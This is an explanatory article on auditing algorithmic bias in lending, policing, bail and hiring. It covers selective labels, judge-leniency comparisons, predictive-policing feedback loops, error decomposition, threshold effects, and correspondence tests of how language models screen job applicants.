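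Reversal also requires the decision-makers to use information that the developers lack. If the data recorded behaviour, the model could compare equally suspicious people from the two sides. The recorded outcomes must also be accurate, so the result would not hold if officers planted evidence on northsiders. The model's inputs must also include group membership or allow it to be inferred. Otherwise, the effect on the gap between groups can go in either direction. Under fairly mild conditions, the result still holds when officers' judgements contain random error, but Rambachan and Roth warn that other kinds of discrimination, such as stereotyping, may behave differently.

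The researchers tried the three labels on records from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, which contain over 350,000 searches from 2008 to 2013. They left the officers' stated reasons for each stop out of the models' inputs, then deleted some searches to simulate officers applying a different threshold to each race. As the simulated prejudice against Black pedestrians grew, the model trained on search results placed fewer of them in the riskier half, while the other two models placed more of them there. This shows that the effect persists in a finite sample of messy data. It is not evidence that New York's officers behaved like those in the theory, because the researchers added the prejudice themselves.

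Reversing a firm's prejudice is also a poor substitute for accuracy. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) compares a model that reverses the prejudice with one that copies it, and finds that the firm does better with the reversing model up to a certain level of prejudice and better with the copying model above that level.

An auditor therefore cannot tell from an institution's past discrimination alone which direction its records will bias a model. A plaintiff who shows that a company's managers rejected qualified women has not shown that its screening model underrates women. The model probably does if it was trained to predict the managers' decisions. If it was trained to predict later job performance, the managers' prejudice may have led it to overrate women, unless the same managers also wrote the performance reviews.

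### Auditing with half the outcomes

Error rates are also hard to measure when outcomes are missing. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for testing a new system come from the decisions it is meant to improve. Liu and colleagues cite research in which testing lending models on approved applicants systematically misrepresented accuracy and fairness among all applicants.

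One remedy is to train a second model to predict the missing outcomes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) contrasts this with the "naive" approach of measuring disparity only among accepted people. Such predictions usually rely on an assumption that statisticians call missing at random, which means that among people who look the same in the data, those with a recorded outcome are no different from those without one. The assumption fails if officers or judges act on things they don't write down. In the invented city, 30 per cent of the southsiders whom officers searched carried contraband, compared with 5 per cent (40 of 800) of those they didn't search. Applying the 30 per cent rate to those 800 people would give 240 carriers, 200 too many.

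An auditor can sometimes reach a conclusion without any such assumption. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, measure accuracy by the share of wrong classifications and fairness by the gap in selection rates. Their test can show that a better tool exists, whatever the missing outcomes were. When a deployed tool fails the test, they can construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair. A tool that passes may still be a poor one, because passing means only that some possible set of missing outcomes would justify it. The paper is a preliminary draft, and they have not yet applied the method to real data.

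### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Better evidence is available where cases are assigned to decision-makers almost at random. If a court assigns judges by rota rather than by the nature of the case, each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. A lenient judge then releases some defendants whom a strict judge would have detained, so their outcomes can be observed. The following figures are invented, and "misconduct" means missing a court date or being arrested again before trial.

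| Judge, with 1,000 defendants each | Released | Misconduct | Rate among those released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 700 | 140 | 20% |
| Middling | 800 | 176 | 22% |
| Lenient | 900 | 216 | 24% |

An auditor can use this table to test whether using a risk score to decide whom to jail would work better than the middling judge's decisions. The auditor takes the 900 people whom the lenient judge released and imagines jailing the 100 with the highest scores. If 60 of those 100 committed misconduct, the other 800 account for 156 cases, compared with the middling judge's 176. The test requires no guesses about missing outcomes because the lenient judge released everyone in it.

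*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), which shares three authors with *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, had earlier used this kind of comparison to study bail in New York. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, the city could in principle have jailed 42 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime by detaining the riskiest defendants first. Black and Hispanic people, who made up nine in ten of those in jail, would have gained most. The 42 per cent figure is less certain than the comparison between judges because it involves releasing people whom judges had jailed, and nobody observed what those people would have done if released.

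The table can also help estimate the missing outcomes. The misconduct rate rises by 2 points for each extra 100 releases, so a judge who released all 1,000 defendants would have a rate of about 26 per cent. From the lenient judge's records alone, an auditor could say only that this rate is between 21.6 per cent, if none of the 100 jailed defendants would have committed misconduct, and 31.6 per cent, if all of them would have.

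Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, applied this reasoning to 595,186 New York cases from 2008 to 2013, assigned to 268 judges. They trained a model on released defendants, without using race, and had it recommend release for 73 per cent of all defendants, the city's actual release rate. They then tested whether its recommendations differed between Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

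To answer that, they needed only two averages for each race: the share of defendants who would commit misconduct if released, and the share who would commit it and whom the model would release. To estimate these without knowing what each jailed defendant would have done, they plotted each judge's figures against the judge's release rate and extended the line to a rate of 100 per cent.

| Estimated share of all defendants | White | Black |
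|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct if released | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Would commit misconduct, and the model recommends release | 22.6% | 21.3% |

Among people who would commit misconduct, the model recommended release for about 65 per cent of white defendants and 49 per cent of Black defendants (the second row divided by the first). The gap among people who would not commit misconduct was smaller and not statistically significant. Averaged over both kinds of people, the model recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The raw gap in recommendations was 10.4 points, so differences in potential misconduct explain only about a quarter of it.

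Judges are an undemanding benchmark for both sides of this comparison. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) attributed two thirds of the racial gap in release decisions by judges in the same city to unequal treatment of defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

Missing outcomes had little effect on the measurement. When the researchers used only released defendants, without correcting for the missing outcomes, the model's 7.9-point gap shrank by 1.2 points, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

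### Were the missing outcomes the cause?

A follow-up study, *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024), tested more directly whether missing outcomes caused the disparity. It used a simple scoring formula based on 12 facts about a defendant's record and current charge. When trained in the usual way on released defendants, the formula gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than those of white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The researchers then used the comparison of judges to fit the formula to all defendants. Its average squared error fell by about 12.5 per cent but the racial gap hardly changed, which means the missing outcomes had made the formula less accurate but explained little of the disparity.

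The cause lay in the inputs. For a formula that adds up weighted facts, the gap at equal potential is

Δ = Γ₁β₁ + Γ₂β₂ + … 

Here Γ is the racial difference in one input among people with the same potential, and β is the weight the formula gives that input. If Black defendants were 10 percentage points more likely than equally risky white defendants to have an old felony conviction, and a conviction added 0.2 to the score, that input would contribute 2 points to the gap. In the New York data, every input differed by race in this way, and nearly all these differences raised Black defendants' scores. When the researchers removed the differences from the inputs and refitted the formula to all defendants, the gap disappeared and the error was still 12.1 per cent lower than in the original formula.

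This result also suggests that any bias reversal was too small to outweigh the effect of the inputs. The study of New York's judges found evidence of racial bias in their decisions. If the judges held Black defendants to a stricter standard, the Black defendants they released should have been safer than average, and a model trained on them should have somewhat underestimated the risk of the rest. The formula had no information about race, which may have weakened this effect.

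The method rests on several assumptions. The assignment of judges must be as good as random, which the researchers checked by comparing defendants' characteristics across judges within the same court and period. Judges may affect misconduct only through the decision to release, so the method would fail if lenient judges also gave sterner warnings. The line must also keep its shape up to a release rate of 100 per cent. Some New York judges released 85 per cent of defendants or more, so the line only has to be extended a little. It would have to be extended much further for a recruiter who interviews one applicant in 20, so the method will usually work less well for hiring, even if a firm assigns applications to recruiters at random.

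The method also estimates only the misconduct that the court would have recorded. If police arrest Black defendants more readily for the same behaviour, the estimates of potential misconduct include that distortion.

An experiment could avoid the extrapolation, as when Dana's bank lent to 2,000 applicants regardless of their scores. Courts can hardly release people at random, but an employer could interview a small random sample of the applicants its model rejects.

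### When the tool creates its own records

In the cases so far, human decisions caused the outcomes to be missing. Once a tool is in use, its decisions determine which outcomes the institution records, and those records train the next version. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies this in software that sends police to the areas with the most recorded crime.

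They represent the records as an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two districts. Each day someone draws a ball at random, and an officer patrols the district of that colour. The ball then goes back in the urn, along with another of the same colour if the officer found a crime. Districts with more past records therefore get more patrols, and only patrols produce new records.

When crime is equally common in both districts, the urn does not, on average, correct an initial imbalance, even though every new record is accurate. The long-run share of red balls is a random draw from a beta distribution set by the starting numbers. If the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, that share averages 60 per cent and usually settles between 50 and 70.

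Unequal crime rates produce a different result. If officers find crime on 10 per cent of visits to one district and 11 per cent of visits to the other, the second district eventually gets all the patrols, whatever the starting records were. If patrols were allocated in proportion to crime, it would get about 52 per cent of them.

Ensign and colleagues simulated this with drug crime in Oakland, California. They used past police records to set the starting balls and public health data to estimate true drug use.

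| Share of patrols for the district with the most recorded crime | Against the second-highest district | Against a district with few records |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to estimated drug use | 56.7% | 61.0% |
| In proportion to the starting records | 61.6% | 98.9% |
| After the loop has run | 100% | 100% |

In the comparison between the top district and the second-highest, the old records were only 5 points off and the loop added 38. The old records were already 38 points off in the comparison with the district that had few records, and the loop added 1. The loop still mattered in the second case because it made the initial gap last. If the police had kept the old records but broken the loop, new evidence would have brought the top district's share of patrols down towards 61 per cent. Starting with balanced records would not have been enough, because with the loop in place the top district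 would still have ended up with every patrol.

Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because they enter the records regardless of where the police are. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the model's equations give the top district a share of about 60 per cent against the second-highest, much closer to the correct 56.7. But this assumes that residents' reports reflect the true crime rate everywhere, which Ensign and colleagues doubt.

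### Telling a loop from an old bias

An auditor can start by splitting the records at the date the tool went live, since the tool cannot have caused any gap that existed before then. If the north side had 60 per cent of the crimes that patrols discovered before deployment and 75 per cent two years later, a loop could explain the 15-point rise, but so could a real increase in crime there. A real increase should also show up in residents' calls, whereas a loop should mainly affect crimes that officers find themselves. Comparison with a similar city that doesn't use the software would help to rule out other changes in policing.

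A gap that stays the same is harder to interpret. It could reflect an old bias with no loop, or a loop that maintains an old bias, as in the urn with equal crime rates. The loop may also predate the software, if the police had already spent years sending patrols wherever they had made arrests.

An auditor can test for a feedback loop by breaking it. Ensign and colleagues did this by discarding some of the crimes that patrols discovered, and more of them where patrols were more frequent. If one of two districts gets 90 per cent of patrols, the software receives 10 per cent of the crimes they find there and 90 per cent of those they find in the other. In their simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing program, the ordinary version's predictions swung widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct shares. With the filter, they stayed around the correct shares, though they were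 still noisy. An auditor with the software and the daily patrol logs could run it on both the filtered and unfiltered records. If the gap shrinks with the filtered records, uneven patrolling was sustaining it. Sending a few patrols to randomly chosen districts would be a stronger test, because neither the software nor past patrol habits would have influenced where those records came from.

Loops in lending and hiring can be harder to notice because a refusal leaves no outcome. A bank will learn from defaults if its model is too generous to stallholders, but if the model is too harsh, the bank will turn away people like Dana who would have repaid, and its records will never show the mistake.

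## Testing the model with the data held fixed

Dana's bank can't change how its managers treated past customers, but it can train another model on the same records and see whether the gap between groups changes. If the gap shrinks, the part that disappeared was bias the first model introduced, because both models learned from the same records. An auditor who can retrain the model can change one modeling choice at a time and test every version on the same applicants, none of whom were in the training data.

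### Noise, bias and variance

A model can make more mistakes about one group for several reasons, and they call for different repairs. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error into three parts:

- Noise is the error that the best possible model would still make with the inputs it has. Two stallholders may hand in identical forms, and only one of them may repay.
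- Statistical bias, which has nothing to do with prejudice, is the error from a training method whose typical prediction differs from the best possible one. It is large when the model is too simple for the pattern, like a straight line fitted to a curve.
- Variance is the error that arises because predictions depend on which past customers happen to be in the training data.

The gap in error between two groups is the sum of the gaps in these three parts. Suppose all stallholders hand in identical forms and 80 per cent repay, while all salaried applicants hand in identical forms and 90 per cent repay. The bank draws many training samples and trains a model on each. Across the models, the stallholders' predicted chance of repaying averages 60 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The salaried applicants' predicted chance averages 90 per cent, with a standard deviation of 10 points.

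| Part of the average squared error | Stallholders | Salaried | Gap | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.07 | Better inputs |
| Statistical bias | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | A richer model |
| Variance | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 | More data |
| Total | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.14 | |

For stallholders, the noise is 0.8 × 0.2, the statistical bias is (0.8 − 0.6)² and the variance is 0.2². Splitting error into noise, statistical bias and variance also works for yes-or-no predictions, except that variance reduces the error wherever the model's usual answer is wrong.

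Half of this gap is noise, which no model using the same form can remove. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, a model can equalise the groups' errors only if it gets more information or predicts less well than it could. Many fairness methods equalise errors by making the model predict less well.

Statistical bias counts as introduced, because the developers could have chosen a richer model. Noise counts as introduced if the bank had stallholders' takings on file and left them out, and as inherited if nobody recorded them. Variance is harder to classify, because a shortage of stallholders in the records is inherited, but the developers could have reduced its effect by averaging several models.

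Inputs that are equally unreliable for everyone can still harm one group more. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) shows that random errors in an input flatten the fitted line and so pull predictions towards the overall average. The model is then most wrong about a group whose average is far from the overall one.

An auditor can estimate variance by retraining the model on resampled data. Bias and noise are harder to estimate because they are defined relative to the best possible model, which *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) notes is typically not available. But noise is the same for every model with the same inputs, so it cancels out when an auditor compares two such models.

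### New random seeds

Training usually involves random choices, such as the order in which the program reads the records. A seed is a number that fixes these choices. The auditor should begin by retraining the model several times with different seeds, because the spread in the results shows how large a difference chance alone can make.

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared six versions of a speech model that differed only in their random seed. For Black speakers, the group the model served worst, the results varied 2.7 times as widely as expected from a single version's margin of error. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) traces most of this kind of variation in neural networks to the order of the training data. The order matters because the models are less certain about groups with few examples.

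Accuracy tends to vary much less between models than the gap in selection rates does. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) trained thousands of models on public data about credit, employment and mortgages, splitting the data at random each time. The gap in selection rates often varied by about 20 per cent between the most and least unequal models, while accuracy almost always varied by less than 5 per cent. They used samples of only 3,000 people, and expect less variation with the much larger datasets that lenders hold.

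Model multiplicity is the existence of models that are about equally accurate but differ in other ways. They may differ in how they work internally or in what they predict for a particular person, according to *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025). *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) also describes fairness multiplicity, in which such models meet a fairness criterion to different degrees.

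If the bank's gap ranges from 4 to 10 points across random seeds, a deployed model's 10-point gap is partly due to chance in training. A 3-point change in a later experiment may also be due to chance, so the auditor needs to repeat that experiment with several seeds. If the gap barely changes across seeds, its cause is something the seeds don't affect.

### Another type of model

The next experiment changes the type of model. If a more flexible model narrows the gap by more than changing the random seed could, the original was probably too simple for one of the groups. If a simpler model narrows it, the original probably had too much variance. If several types produce the same gap, the auditor should look at the inputs, the label and real differences between the groups.

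*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* compared two possible replacements for RisCanvi, the risk assessment tool used in Catalan prisons. One combines many decision trees, and the other is a formula that adds up whole-number points for each risk factor. On people released in 2019, balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of reoffenders and non-reoffenders classified correctly) was 70.7 per cent for the trees and 70.0 per cent for the formula. But the largest gap in false positive rates between any two groups was 11.4 percentage points for the trees and 2.5 for the formula.

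But on the training data, the points formula had the larger gap, at 30.1 points compared with 17.8. The two sets of people were quite different because, to make use of recent cases, the researchers had trained the models on everyone released between 2010 and 2014 but only on the reoffenders among people released from 2015 to 2018. The 2019 result is the better guide to how the models would perform in use. However, it comes from a single year, and an auditor would want it repeated before crediting the formula with an 8.9-point improvement.

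A small gap is not always a good sign. RisCanvi's gap was only 7.5 points in 2019, partly because it flagged so few people that it missed 84 per cent of those who reoffended.

### Each group on its own

An auditor can also train a separate model for each group and compare the gap with that of a shared model. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, calculate an amplification factor:

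*k* = gap in accuracy with a shared model / gap in accuracy with separate models

If *k* is above 1, sharing a model has widened the gap. The tests used image tasks with two equally large groups of pictures, where knowing a picture's group gave no clue to the right answer. In one task, the easy group contained flowers and aquatic mammals, and the hard group contained carnivores and other medium-sized mammals. Across 30 such tasks, *k* was 1.19 ± 0.12 for ResNet-18, a widely used image network, and 0.84 for LeNet, a much simpler one.

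Bell and Sagun's explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. When one group is easier to learn, a model trained on both groups learns that group well at the other's expense. LeNet seems to avoid this, but the simple models in the study were also inaccurate overall, so they may have narrowed the gap by doing badly on both groups.

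A balanced training set doesn't rule out introduced bias. The effect also appeared when Bell and Sagun trained ResNet-18 to estimate age from photographs of faces, with equal numbers of photographs and the same mix of ages in each racial category. The shared model was least accurate on faces that annotators had labelled Black. In all but one comparison with another group, the accuracy gap was wider than separate models would have produced. For faces labelled white, the gaps were narrower than expected.

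Chen and colleagues found that separate models made more errors about both groups, because each model had fewer cases to learn from. Sharing a model may still have harmed one of the groups, since the loss of data could outweigh any benefit from separation. The clearest evidence of such harm is a group whose own model makes fewer errors about it despite having less data. A gap between groups that remains with separate models has some other cause, such as the inputs, the label or how hard one group's cases are for that type of model.

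### More data, or less

Collecting more records takes time, but an auditor can estimate what they would be worth by taking some away. The auditor trains the model on 1,000 cases, then 2,000, then 5,000, and plots each group's error. Chen and colleagues fit a curve to each group:

error = α*n*^(−β) + δ

Here *n* is the number of training cases, and α and β describe how quickly the error falls. The first term shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The last term, δ, is the error that would remain with unlimited data, made up of noise and any remaining statistical bias.

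They applied this to a model that predicts from US census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. It missed 44.8 per cent of high-earning women and 38.8 per cent of high-earning men. The gap in missed high earners shrank by 40 per cent as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, and the curves suggest it would settle at about 4 points. The model also wrongly predicted high earnings for 11.1 per cent of lower-earning men and 3.3 per cent of lower-earning women, and the curves suggest that more data would leave this gap at about 8 points.

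The next step is to locate the remaining errors. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2 per cent of high-earning women but 15.7 per cent of high-earning men. The available facts may explain managers' pay better for men than for women. Chen and colleagues suggest that more detailed job categories could help.

You can't tell from a group's size alone whether it needs more data. When Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from the notes of 25,879 patients, the error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4 per cent of the sample, and not for white patients, who made up 70.8 per cent. A group may also need more than an equal share of the data. In Bell and Sagun's age experiment, adding photographs of Black people until they outnumbered each other group by about 1.6 to one narrowed the gap. Doubling the weight of the existing photographs of Black people helped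 less, but it needed no new data, so it is also evidence that the model introduced part of the gap.

None of this helps if the label is distorted, as it was in Suresh and Guttag's hiring example.

### Weak inputs

Many training programs use gradient descent, which adjusts the weights on the inputs in small steps. Leino, Black and colleagues found in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) that when data are scarce, this method gives too much weight to inputs that only weakly predict the label. One such input does little harm, but if hundreds of them favor the same label, the model predicts that label too often. In simulations this happened even when both labels were equally common, and the effect faded as the number of training cases grew.

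Their remedy keeps the most influential inputs in each direction and drops the rest, as long as accuracy on the training data doesn't fall. They also applied it to the features a neural network extracts from pictures. One network, trained to predict whether people had labelled a celebrity's photograph "attractive", gave the more common answer 7.7 percentage points too often. Dropping weak features cut the excess to 0.2 points and raised accuracy from 79.6 to 79.9 per cent.

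These figures measure how often a model gives one answer, so an auditor would have to calculate them separately for each group. If dropping weak inputs narrows the gap between groups without reducing accuracy, the training method introduced the part of the gap that disappeared. If accuracy also falls, the inputs carried information about the label, though not necessarily about the target outcome.

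An auditor who can't retrain a model may be able to switch off some of its features instead. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) looked for visual features that would have to appear or disappear for an image model to correct its mistakes. Suppressing the most suspicious ones raised accuracy for the worst-served group by up to 17.9 percentage points on a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds.

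### Moving the threshold

A threshold can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in decisions. Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, imagine a company that hired 49 per cent of its female applicants and 51 per cent of its male ones. A model that knows only an applicant's sex gives every woman a score of 0.49 and every man 0.51. If the company hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, it hires all the men and none of the women, so a 2-point gap becomes a 100-point gap. This is the most accurate yes-or-no rule available, but it matches the old decisions for only 51 per cent of applicants, compared with 50 per cent if the company hired everybody.

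Plecko and Bareinboim measure this effect with the margin complement, which is the decision (1 for yes, 0 for no) minus the score:

*M* = decision − score

Subtracting the score gives 1 − 0.51 = 0.49 for each man and 0 − 0.49 = −0.49 for each woman, a difference of 0.98. Adding the 0.02 difference in scores gives the full gap of 1.

The same calculation works for the bank's trial of 2,000 applicants, where half of the flagged applicants and a tenth of the rest went to collections. Using those rates, 0.5 and 0.1, as the scores gives the following figures.

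| | Group A | Group B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went to collections | 30% | 20% | 10 |
| Average score | 30% | 20% | 10 |
| Flagged | 50% | 25% | 25 |
| Average margin complement | +20 | +5 | 15 |

The scores reproduce the 10-point gap in the records, and the threshold adds 15 points. Retraining the model to make its scores more accurate would not address those 15 points. The bank could use a different threshold, or give loan officers the score without a flag.

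Plecko and Bareinboim also divide both parts of the gap by causal route. The direct route runs from group membership to the decision. The indirect route runs through things that membership affects, such as education. What they call the spurious route reflects background factors that are only correlated with membership, such as age. They applied this method to COMPAS data on white and non-white defendants. Race had no statistically significant direct effect on recorded reoffending, but it did have one on Northpointe's scores. Turning the scores into a yes or no made a further marked difference on all three routes. These results depend on assumptions about what causes what, including that no unrecorded factor distorts the comparison.

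US law lets a company use some criteria that disadvantage a group if the business needs them. Plecko and Bareinboim suggest that regulators state whether that permission covers only the difference already present in the outcome or also any difference the threshold adds.

Moving the threshold requires no retraining, so an auditor can calculate the gap at every threshold. A sudden jump in the gap near the threshold in use means that many members of one group score just on the wrong side of it.

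### Compressing the model

Vendors may compress a finished model so it runs faster or needs less memory. If the original is still available, the auditor can compare the two versions' errors for each group, ideally with several seeds. If a gap appears only in the compressed version, compression introduced it, and using the original may fix it. The comparison should include rare kinds of cases, where compression did the most damage in Hooker's examples.

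Bell and Sagun's experiments suggest that other ways of reducing computation are also worth checking. Their amplification factor fell almost to 1 as they made ResNet-18 wider, which gives it more weights to adjust. The factor was highest early in training, at around 1.2, so stopping early may leave a larger gap.

### Measuring amplification

Bias amplification means a larger group difference in a model's output than in its training data. Zhao and colleagues introduced the usual measure of it in 2017, for models that identify both the objects in a picture and the sex of the person. For each object, it compares the share of men among the model's answers with the share in the training pictures. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) showed that this measure could be misleading.

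One fault is that the measure does not account for how common each group is. The pictures Zhao and colleagues used showed about 2.5 times as many men as women. Men appeared in 56 per cent of the pictures with ovens, which is less than their share of all the pictures, so ovens were in fact associated with women. The measure classed them as associated with men. When the model exaggerated the association between ovens and women, the measure counted this as a reduction in bias.

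The measure also doesn't distinguish errors in identifying objects from errors in identifying sex. Men appeared in 70 per cent of the training pictures with keyboards and 83 per cent of the model's answers. The share rose because the model labelled too many people at keyboards as men. It reported too few keyboards in pictures of men, so repairing the object detector would not have helped.

Wang and Russakovsky's directional measure separates the two errors and allows for the size of each group. For a tool like the bank's, the relevant direction is from group to prediction. For each group, the auditor subtracts the share with the recorded outcome from the share flagged. The auditor then reverses the sign for groups in which the outcome is no more common than average, and averages the results. At the bank, group A contributes 50 − 30 = 20 points and group B contributes −(25 − 20) = −5, so amplification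 is 7.5 points. With two groups, this is always half the amount by which the gap between them widened.

Even a good measure of amplification depends on the threshold. The model in the 2017 study labelled 75.6 per cent of people as men, when the true share was 71.2 per cent. Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the threshold so that the two shares matched, and amplification on the old measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The original researchers' correction had reduced it only to 0.021. Amplification also varies with the random seed, so reports should include a margin of error. Wang and Russakovsky surveyed 48 fairness papers and found that 25 did not include one.

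A more basic problem is that amplification compares a model with its label rather than with the target outcome. Suppose again that impatient managers caused 100 of group A's 300 collections cases, and that the true default rate is 20 per cent in both groups. A model that flagged 30 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B would show no amplification, yet its 10-point gap would come entirely from the managers. If the model narrowed the gap to 4 points, the measure would show a reduction in bias, even though the correct gap is zero.

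Wang and Russakovsky's real example is COMPAS, where they found amplification close to zero at almost every threshold but a large gap in false positive rates. They warn against treating low amplification as proof of fairness when the labels come from arrests. ProPublica's counts suggest the amplification may be larger than they found. COMPAS flagged 59 per cent of Black defendants and 35 per cent of white defendants, a gap of 24 points, compared with 12 points for recorded rearrest. The gap is therefore twice as large in the flags as in the rearrests, although the directional measure is only 6 points.

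### Equally accurate alternatives

If the bank's auditor finds an equally accurate version of the model with a gap 6 points smaller, those 6 points are introduced bias, whatever the developers intended. Kleinberg and colleagues' retraining check would miss them because the alternative predicts no better.

That doesn't prove the developers were careless, since they couldn't know any model's gap before training it. How hard they should have looked is partly a legal question. Under US discrimination law, a firm can be liable for not adopting a less discriminatory alternative that serves its business equally well. But Hays and colleagues find no consistent rule on how much a firm must spend on the search. In 2020 the US housing department said firms need not accept "materially greater costs". In 2023 it said some extra cost would not rule out an alternative.

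Hays and colleagues propose a stopping rule in which developers decide in advance how much a given reduction in the gap is worth, then keep training models until the expected benefit of one more is less than its cost. Their method uses the models trained so far to calculate an upper limit on that benefit, which a firm could show to a court. In their experiments, after about 60 models, each new one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point on average. Training cost about $0.00004 per model, so a developer of a similarly small model could hardly cite cost as a reason for never trying a second seed. Large commercial models cost far more to retrain.

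The apparent improvement may also be partly luck. The model with the smallest measured gap out of 60 probably has a somewhat larger true gap, so the auditor should measure it again on new applicants. An unsuccessful search doesn't show that the rest of the gap is inherited, because it covers only the choices the developers varied. A different label or an unused column might have changed the gap more than any seed did. "Equally accurate" also refers only to predicting the label, so two models that tie at predicting collections may differ at predicting default.

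Choosing between equally accurate models can also change the prediction for an individual. The Catalan study assembled 78 points formulas with similar accuracy and similar gaps. Any two agreed on 91 per cent of predictions, but for about 30 per cent of prisoners at least one formula disagreed with the others. The researchers suggest giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the formulas produces. On the 2019 releases, this reduced the largest gap in false positive rates to 0.5 points and kept balanced accuracy at 70.6 per cent. But this method missed 31 per cent of the people who reoffended, compared with 17 per cent for the ordinary points formula.

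## Comparing hiring screeners with human hiring

An auditor who can't retrain a hiring screener can still look for the source of its bias by comparing its preferences with those of the employer's past recruiters. If both favour the same people, the screener may have learned to do so from the recruiters' decisions. If the screener has a preference that the recruiters never showed, the cause probably lies elsewhere.

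Amazon's abandoned résumé tool is the standard example of inherited bias. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual account, in which Amazon trained the tool on past hiring data from male-dominated technical jobs and it then marked down résumés containing the word "women". The public evidence is thin, since the story goes back to a 2018 news report by Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters and outside researchers have not been able to test the tool or examine its training data.

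Two faults could have produced the same penalty. If the tool predicted whom recruiters would hire, and recruiters had rejected a larger share of women than of men, it copied their decisions. A shortage of women in the records wouldn't by itself make a model predict that women are less likely to be hired. But if the tool scored résumés by their resemblance to those of past employees, it could have marked down résumés containing any word that was rare among them, even if recruiters had treated men and women alike. In that case, much of the bias came from the tool's design.

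### Testing employers

Correspondence tests measure an employer's preferences directly. Researchers send out invented applications that are identical except for a signal of the applicant's group, usually the name, and count the replies. In the best-known test, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Applicants with distinctively White names got 50 per cent more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) puts this gap at about 3.2 percentage points.

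Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022) ran a much larger test, sending about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 firms. They also found that employers favoured White names. Gao and colleagues put the gap at 1.6 points, citing a comparison within employers and occupations, while Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) put it at 2.1 in *Monocultural Biases*. Some firms discriminated much more than others.

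Human hiring favours men less consistently than the Amazon story suggests. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) takes its human benchmark from a review of 169 correspondence experiments in several countries. On average, women got 4 per cent more positive responses than equally qualified men. Black applicants got 32 per cent fewer than White applicants, and disabled applicants got 41 per cent fewer than non-disabled applicants. A screener that favours Black applicants therefore reverses the usual human preference, but one that favours women may only be exaggerating an existing one.

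### The same test on language models

Many employers now screen applicants with a general language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. They describe the job, paste in a résumé and ask the model to assess the applicant. The model has usually had no access to the employer's records, so its preferences must come from its training text, its developer's choices or the way the employer uses it.

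Gao and colleagues copied the design of Kline, Rose and Walters as closely as they could. They took about 6,000 real entry-level job postings in the United States and wrote four pairs of applicant profiles for each. The profiles in a pair had the same education, work history and age, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. A second test compared male and female names in the same way. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview. The race test used 24,024 pairs per model, and the gender test used 48,048 for all but one model.

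The table gives the gaps in percentage points. A plus sign means the model favoured White applicants or men, and brackets mark gaps that were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | (−0.35) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
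| Llama-3.3-70B | (−0.16) | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | (−0.03) |
| GPT-oss-120b | (−0.16) | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | −0.40 | no result |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | (−0.14) | (+0.11) |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, was the only one that favoured White applicants or men. Nine of the other 13 models favoured Black applicants, and four had no clear racial gap. On the gender test, ten of the other 12 favoured women, and two had no clear gap. Three of the smallest gaps (Gemini and Grok on race, Gemma on gender) are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

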